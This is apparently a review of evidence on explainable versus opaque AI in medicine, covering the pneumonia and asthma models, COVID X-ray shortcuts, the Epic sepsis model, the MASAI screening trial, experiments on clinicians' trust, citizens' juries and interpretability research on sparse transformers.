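|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.6% | 73.1% | 2.15 → 1.84 |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.1% | 75.3% | 2.06 → 1.76 |
| Smoking, decision tree | 76.1% | 75.6% | 2.56 → 2.20 |
| Smoking, random forest | 75.7% | 75.5% | 2.56 → 2.20 |

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both outcomes. The largest loss was 1.5 percentage points, and in one case accuracy rose slightly. This trade-off is separate from the one between simple and complex models, since the number of features stayed the same and using clearer features doesn't turn a random forest into a simpler type of model. The ratings are shaky because only 54 of 163 responses were usable, which left about 13 ratings per feature, and people disagreed a good deal.

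Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the resulting explanations better, and some of the wording suggests that clear features are not enough. One explanation describes a customer's contract as neither month-to-month nor one-year, so the reader has to work out that it is for two years.

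## Faults and successes of opaque models in medical practice

The best-known case against opaque models in medicine centres on a feature that everybody understands, whether a patient has asthma. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why the project decided not to use its most accurate models on patients.

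### Asthma and the pneumonia models

Those models were neural networks. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another set their AUC was higher by about 0.02. The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. Its predictions were less accurate, but people could read the rules. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

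The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that lowered their death rate.

The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, since the logistic regression had, although nobody observed it inside the networks. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics. They worried more that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get extra care and therefore seem to be at low risk. So the project chose logistic regression, in which the researchers could correct the asthma problem by changing one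 coefficient. On the first set of patients, logistic regression ranked nine fewer pairs correctly in every hundred than the neural networks did.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second set of patients with an additive model that included ten pairs of features. They trained each method on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
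| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The comparison did not include the old neural network. If the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's, it was about 0.86, and the additive model had closed most of that gap. Caruana and colleagues did not test the additive model on the patients for whom the network had led by 0.09, so it is unknown whether a readable model could have closed the larger gap.

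The graph for asthma again showed it lowering the predicted risk, and a doctor could remove this fault by deleting or redrawing the graph. Other graphs showed the same effect for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s project had missed both, although it had a readable model. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found no recorded heart rates in that range, apparently because staff had entered every normal one as zero.

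Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the asthma fault. Suppose 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they get intensive care, and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will look accurate on the records of any hospital that gives them intensive care, so external validation would have exposed the fault only if the other hospitals treated asthmatics differently. Correcting the prediction to 20% would make the model safer for deciding whom to send home, but would lower its measured accuracy on those records.

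London defended the asthma rating as a correct forecast and blamed the data and the question, not the network's opacity. Every patient's outcome partly reflected treatment that the data did not record, so the data could not show anyone's risk before treatment. A hospital could still use such a model to find patients who needed more than the usual care. London thought even a simple model would have learned that asthmatics do badly without intensive care if the data had included full details of treatment.

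London is right about the cause, but the researchers discovered by reading a rule that they had asked the wrong question. Better data would have helped only if enough asthmatics had gone without intensive care for a model to learn what happened to them. London's safeguard is to test the model in a trial of the decision it was meant to inform. Such a trial could have exposed the fault, but perhaps only after asthmatics had died at home. If few of the participants had asthma, the average result might even have favoured the model.

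### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see what such networks learn. Like the earlier teams, they took positive and negative images from different sources, with 408 positives from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negatives from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sets of images therefore predicted the diagnosis, even if it had nothing to do with the lungs.

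The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones also did badly, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small markers that radiographers add to show left and right. The style of these markers differed between the positive and negative images. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised the odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture,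 where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

The Spanish test would have been reason enough for a hospital not to use the networks, but it could not show what was wrong with them. The saliency maps suggested several causes, and the swaps confirmed two. Anyone who can edit an image and rerun the model can make such swaps without access to the network's internal workings, but the researchers needed the maps to make a good guess about what to change.

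DeGrave and colleagues also showed how a network that relies on a shortcut could still pass external validation. Their networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back or back to front, and could still do so at new hospitals. If men are more likely to test positive at both the original hospital and a new one, for instance, a network can do fairly well at both partly by recognising men. It would then fail on the patients for whom doctors most need an X-ray, those whose sex and posture don't help predict the test result.

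DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require explainable AI before using such models. Their results support looking for shortcuts but not choosing a simpler model, because the shortcuts were in the images and any model trained on those images could learn them. A smaller network lost as much performance at new hospitals as the large one, and so did a logistic regression on features extracted by a network trained on everyday photographs.

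Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that are each designed to detect one kind of shortcut. These networks could tell positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. They can miss shortcuts they weren't designed to detect, such as the markers and posture found in the earlier study, which took its Spanish positives from one of those three collections.

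### Faults that appeared in hospitals

Outside researchers found the weakness of the Epic Sepsis Model by counting its mistakes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) compared its warnings with what happened during 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. Only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients a warning is most likely to help.

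The company had reported much better results, partly because its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

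This model, often cited as a warning about black boxes, was simple. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* as a logistic regression that its owner kept secret. They suspect that it performed badly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders may warn them of something they already know. Anyone allowed to read the list of predictors could have raised this objection before a hospital used the model, but finding that it missed two-thirds of the cases in Michigan required a test on local patients.

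Epic's second version, released in 2022, is harder to interpret because it combines many decision trees. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version was more accurate at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. This is a success for an opaque model, but not a controlled comparison of opaque and simple models, because Epic had also fixed earlier problems with the method and tuned the new version to each hospital's records.

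Even the new version produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the visits it flagged did not involve sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch that many ranged from 14 to 37 between sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more alarms. The study did not measure whether the warnings saved lives. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

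Poor lighting in Thailand, which Grote mentions in *The Allure of Simplicity*, caused a different kind of fault. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, could not grade some photographs taken in poor light. In those cases a saliency map had no prediction to explain, and a readable model would also have needed clear photographs.

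External validation would have revealed the problem only if the testers had used photographs from clinics like these and counted the unusable ones. Researchers often discard bad images when assembling a test set, which would have hidden this fault. Watching staff use the system for a few days in an ordinary clinic would probably have been the quickest way to find it.

All these cases became known because somebody found a fault. They prove that such faults occur and show which methods can find them. But they cannot show what share of opaque models have serious faults, because unnoticed faults go unreported and few people write case reports about models that work. They also cannot show whether patients do better or worse, on average, when doctors use these models, because that requires a trial.

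### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest test of this kind in breast screening is MASAI, which began in Sweden in April 2021. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes its design. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with Transpara, a deep-learning system developed with more than 200,000 examinations. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

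Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists were to call back women in the top 1% for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

For examinations scoring 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots and scored each one. The radiologists read these images first without the marks and then with them. The marks are a partial explanation, since they show where the software found something but not why it looked suspicious. For the remaining 70% or so of women, the radiologists saw only the overall score. According to Medical Device Network, the researchers think this information creates a "beneficial bias" by encouraging radiologists to be more careful with high-risk images and less ready to raise alarms about low-risk ones.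 The trial tested the whole procedure at once, so it can't show how much the marks contributed.

An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women checked that the procedure was safe. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results for all 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. The table adds detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026).

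| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the procedure passed. The trial established that radiologists could do little more than half the usual reading without a large rise in interval cancers. Lund University, which ran the trial, headed its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases". The headline was true of the women in the trial, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

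Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it rises when screening finds more cancers even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had the standard group's interval rate, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 out of 8.16, or 78%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Most of these were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of benefit. However, some of them might never have made the woman ill, and the trial did not measure deaths.

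MASAI is still the kind of evidence that London and McCoy and colleagues asked for. Nobody had to explain how the network arrived at its scores, and the procedure did at least as well as two radiologists on an outcome that matters to patients. But no group of radiologists in the trial used an interpretable model, so it does not show how explainability would have affected the results. A radiologist also read every examination, so the trial did not test letting the software clear women by itself.

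### From one trial to other hospitals

MASAI used a single reading centre and images from one make of machine, but results from other countries suggest that the benefit extends beyond southern Sweden. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

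Software also changes faster than trials can report. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one, but both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version is unlikely to do worse in practice, but no trial like MASAI has confirmed this.

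Trials of this quality are concentrated in a few areas. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' work, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for image-reading and similar tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy. In both, the software points to something a doctor can examine, and a laboratory can usually determine whether it is cancer. A predicted risk of death can't be checked this way, so success in these tasks is weak evidence for trusting an opaque model to decide whether to admit a pneumonia patient. Many other AI devices reached the US market without any clinical trial.

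Even a large trial can miss a fault that affects few people. Suppose the AI procedure in MASAI had missed every cancer in some unusual 1% of women. That group would include about 530 women in the AI arm, about four of them with cancer. Four more interval cancers would barely have changed the total of about 82, which had a margin of error from 65 to 102. A trial could have missed the pneumonia networks' fault in the same way if few of its patients had asthma.

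Doctors can look for such faults by reviewing cancers that screening missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists re-examined three-dimensional mammograms from 46 women who later had interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had been visible and that 19 had left no sign. An AI system had marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases. In 11 others it had given the examination a raised risk score but marked the wrong place, so a radiologist who relied on the mark would have examined healthy tissue.

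## Experiments and surveys on what people gain from explanations

Much of the case for explainable medical AI depends on doctors noticing the software's mistakes. A misplaced mark on a mammogram, for example, does little harm if the radiologist notices it. Amann and colleagues expected explanations to help doctors see when the software was wrong and overrule it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023.

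Researchers recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states, and showed them cases online. Each case gave the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They assessed two cases without help and then six with predictions from an AI model. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three, for example by making it predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

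The experiment randomly assigned some clinicians to also see an explanation, a saliency map shown as a heat map over the X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted relevant areas of the lungs when the model was accurate. When the model was responding to age, they highlighted signs of low bone density outside the lungs, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

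Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of them. The margin of error ranged from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the maps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half the loss. The extra 1.5 points with the accurate model could also be due to chance. According to the medical news outlet The Hospitalist, the biased model mainly led clinicians to diagnose illnesses the patients did not have. Jabbour told the outlet that her team had expected clinicians to notice the problem, because the maps highlighted only irrelevant areas. A real model's faults would usually be harder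 to see.

The heat maps could still be worth having if the estimates are right. The AI would do more harm than good once its advice was biased in more than about one case in five with predictions alone, or about one in three with heat maps. But no hospital should use a model that is biased anywhere near that often, and the heat maps did not reliably alert clinicians to a biased model.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

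An explanation can raise trust, so people accept a model's advice more often. It can also calibrate trust, so they accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives a doctor yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right for 80 of them. The doctor's final answers might look like this.

| | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | All advice accepted | Right answers |
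|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 8 | 72 | 76 |
| Explanation that raises trust | 72 | 16 | 88 | 76 |
| Explanation that calibrates trust | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

With the explanation that raises trust, the doctor accepts eight more pieces of correct advice and eight more of wrong advice, so the doctor is right no more often than before. With the calibrating explanation, the doctor accepts about as much advice as before but gives 12 more right answers. Choosing between the two explanations by how much they increase trust would therefore mean choosing the wrong one. The model alone would be right 80 times, and the doctor does better than that only with the calibrating explanation.

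An experiment can distinguish these two effects only if some of the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made people more accurate, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Both explanations do equally well on the 80 correct pieces of advice in the table.

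*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% on average, but that trust did not become better calibrated. Although the system also displayed its certainty for each prediction, clinicians trusted high-certainty and low-certainty predictions about equally, with average trust scores of 6.95 and 6.96.

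*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the kind of explanation. The samples ranged from 2 to 295 physicians, and the risk of bias was at least moderate in every study. None of the studies assessed how much trust the AI deserved.

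Two of the studies looked at what clinicians did with the advice. In one, 41 practitioners who worked with chemotherapy prescriptions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations. In the other, marks on X-rays made emergency and internal medicine doctors more accurate but had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Neither group became more confident in its diagnoses. A survey of confidence would therefore not have shown the benefit to the non-specialists, who presumably had more to learn from being shown where to look.

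More recent studies of accuracy have found small gains or none. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their system named the features that dermatologists look for and showed where it had found them. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. However, they all saw the images with the prediction alone first and with the explanation second, so the second look may account for some or all of the gain.

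*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% on their own to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. Here too, the surgeons saw the explanation last, so any benefit from practice would have made it look more helpful than it was. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

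### Whether a person and a model do better together

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a problem with earlier experiments that had credited explanations with improving people's decisions. In nearly all of them, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. In the house-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, people were off by $331,000 on average without a model and by $232,000 with one, while the model alone was off by $200,000. When the model is more accurate than they are, people can improve simply by copying it more often, so an explanation that only raises trust will look helpful.

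Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. Workers judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

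Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation could be the words LIME identified as most influential or a passage one of the researchers had chosen as the most convincing. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME's explanation was added. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding an explanation of any kind did not significantly improve their results.

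The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong (the table's second row). On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less.

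As a remedy, they also had the AI highlight the evidence for its two most likely answers, instead of only its top one, when it was unsure. People then accepted its doubtful advice less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Rejecting wrong advice is enough when a question has only two possible answers, but on a logic question with four, a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

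In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

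Explanations made almost no difference to either result. Compared with the better of the person or the AI alone, the combination scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Compared with people alone, it scored 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. The experiments being compared also differed in many other ways, including the task and the type of AI, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns who gets explanations. Some explanations could also have helped while others did harm, leaving an average difference close to zero. Still, if explanations usually produced a large benefit, it should have been visible in the 142 results from studies that used them.

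Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI on photographs of birds. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer.

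If so, doctors who know little about a case have more to gain from an explanation but cannot easily tell a good one from a bad one, while doctors who know a good deal can use it to find a mistake but need it less. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend putting less effort into studying explanations and more into dividing work between people and AI. In one experiment they describe, an AI classified only the images on which it estimated it would do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. However, only three of the 106 experiments had divided the work in advance, and their combined result was not statistically significant.

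### How two citizens' juries voted

All these experiments treat explanation as a means to better decisions. Members of the public might want explanations for other reasons, or might not want them if providing them made decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that considered this in England in February 2019. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing the evidence.

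The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. System A explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, which listed the factors that mattered but not how they affected the decision. System C was more accurate than an expert and explained nothing. The jurors voted separately on diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case involving the risk of reoffending.

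| Scenario | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors said accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. They thought stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. One group compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, when "you just need to know that you won". That comparison leaves out the patients who did not get the kidney. Rueda and colleagues had those patients' families in mind when they argued that organ allocation needs reasons. Some jurors still considered system C the fairest, because it would judge only how well the organ suited the patient.

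In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations that people could act on. A rejected applicant could learn what to improve, and an offender what to work on in rehabilitation. Jurors also suspected that the data behind these decisions were more subjective and more likely to be biased, and wanted people to be able to challenge the results. Not all of them agreed, and one pointed out that system C would remove the biases of individual officers. In recruitment, jurors also doubted that there was always a single best candidate, which made accuracy less important.

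Some of these results are fragile because there were only 36 jurors. In the recruitment scenario, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B, while those in Manchester split equally among the three systems. The choice of witnesses may also have influenced the difference between medicine and the other fields. The medical scenarios included testimony from a patient waiting for a kidney and from a support worker for people who have had strokes. In the other scenarios, the witnesses were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, not job applicants or defendants.

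The organisers also set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. The votes therefore show what the jurors would choose if explainable systems were less accurate, but not whether they are. Kidney matching relies largely on tables of medical measurements, and benchmarks suggest that explainable models may lose little accuracy on such data.

### Stakes and scarcity

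Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) questioned 2,475 people in seven studies for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They first asked how important it was that people could understand an AI's decisions, even if it performed accurately. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.7 in representative samples from both the United States and Britain. In the first study, people rated understanding as most important when AI reviewed parole and least important when it organised pictures.

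The researchers then varied the stakes and the supply of the resource in five scenarios, such as allocating vaccines and giving out spare seats on a flight. The 84 participants rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high (by 0.33 standard deviations) and when the resource was scarce (by 0.19). In a further study, people cared slightly less about explanations when the AI was more accurate, but still rated them as more than moderately important for a system that was right 90% of the time.

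None of those questions required people to trade accuracy for explainability. In the last study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further towards it when the stakes were high or the supply was scarce. These same conditions had made other people care more about explanations.

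The paper's title makes this preference sound stronger than it was. Judging by the published test statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, which suggests that opinion was divided. High stakes moved the average by 0.06 standard deviations and scarcity by 0.03. When the researchers made the contrast between situations less obvious, the effect of scarcity was no longer significant. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well it explains itself. A hospital is more likely to choose between two models that differ in accuracy by a few percentage points.

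The jurors' reasons suggest that whether the person could use the explanation, either to change something or to contest the decision, mattered more than the stakes. High stakes cannot explain why the juries voted differently, because a wrong decision about an offender can be as serious as a rejected kidney. Nussberger and colleagues did not systematically vary whether people could use the explanation, but their main results held when they controlled for whether people thought a decision was reversible.

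### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from one

Clinicians say they want explanations too. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of acute care, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases their trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the survey did not ask how much accuracy they would give up for it. Doctors also have reasons to want explanations because they may have to justify a decision to the patient and take the blame if it goes wrong.

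People can find an explanation useful even when it doesn't make them more accurate. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of those who saw expert-written explanations of beer reviews found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. The gap was 16 percentage points for book reviews and 18 for logic questions. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. A company that tested its product by asking users whether the explanations helped could therefore get a favorable answer even if the explanations didn't improve users' decisions.

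Experiments with written cases may overestimate or underestimate the effect of explanations in hospitals. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* notes that simulated cases leave out what a clinician would see in person, such as changes in the skin or unusual responses to questions. A doctor at the bedside might use such signs to reject bad advice without any explanation, or to recognise that an explanation makes no sense for this patient. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw only three predictions from a biased model. Someone who used it every day might notice the bias, or might get used to agreeing with the model and stop looking at the heat maps. Only a study in working hospitals, with some doctors receiving explanations and others not, could show which is more common.

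These experiments also mainly tested explanations added to a model's output, so they provide little evidence about doctors who use a points score they can work out themselves. They don't measure most of what the jurors wanted, either. An experiment on accuracy measures whether a recruiter who sees an explanation picks better candidates, while the jurors were thinking of the applicant who learns which essential requirement she failed to meet. Knowing this could help her even if it didn't make the recruiter more accurate. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to follow rejected applicants to their next application.

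## The cost of interpretability in large neural networks

Most of the models in those experiments produced a single label or number. Sarkar predicted that explanation would fall behind in far larger networks. Language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, are now the best test of that prediction. Some researchers train language models with a structure that is easier to understand, which may make them less capable. Others study an ordinary model after training, which doesn't change its performance but may explain only part of what it does.

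### Networks with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured how much performance language models lose when their structure is made readable. They trained small models on Python code. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, contains layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies numbers from earlier in the network by weights, adds up the products, and passes on a result. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron depends a little on nearly everything before it.

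After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left.

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each one, another program searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average value. The researchers called this set a circuit and counted its connections. When a sparse and a dense model predicted code about equally well, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

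One circuit, with only nine connections, closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

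Freezing everything outside the circuits left the model's performance on the tasks intact, while removing the circuits ruined it. The experiment is close to a test Sullivan proposed, which is to remove whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues caution that freezing components at their averages is not a perfect test of faithfulness.

Another circuit gave a more impressive result, because the explanation of how it worked predicted an unknown fault. The model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and on such lists the model did use one bracket where it needed two. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

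At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gave it smaller circuits but worse predictions, trading accuracy for interpretability. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones. If a dense model cost $10,000 to train, its sparse equivalent would cost between $1 million and $10 million, and would also be more expensive to run. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

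The nine connections explain one behaviour almost completely, and the rest of the network can be left out of the explanation without loss. This is evidence against the idea that explanations have to get longer as networks grow. But the behaviour, choosing a quotation mark, is a tiny task, and the researchers took about a day to interpret each of the three circuits they studied closely. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, and accept that some of it may have no simple description.

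A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Sparse models might also help people understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to follow the internal steps of a dense one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use a single mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

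### Language models with built-in concepts

*Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, extends the idea behind concept bottleneck models from images to text. It introduces an 8-billion-parameter model that can trace each token it writes to the earlier text, to concepts people recognise, and to its training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

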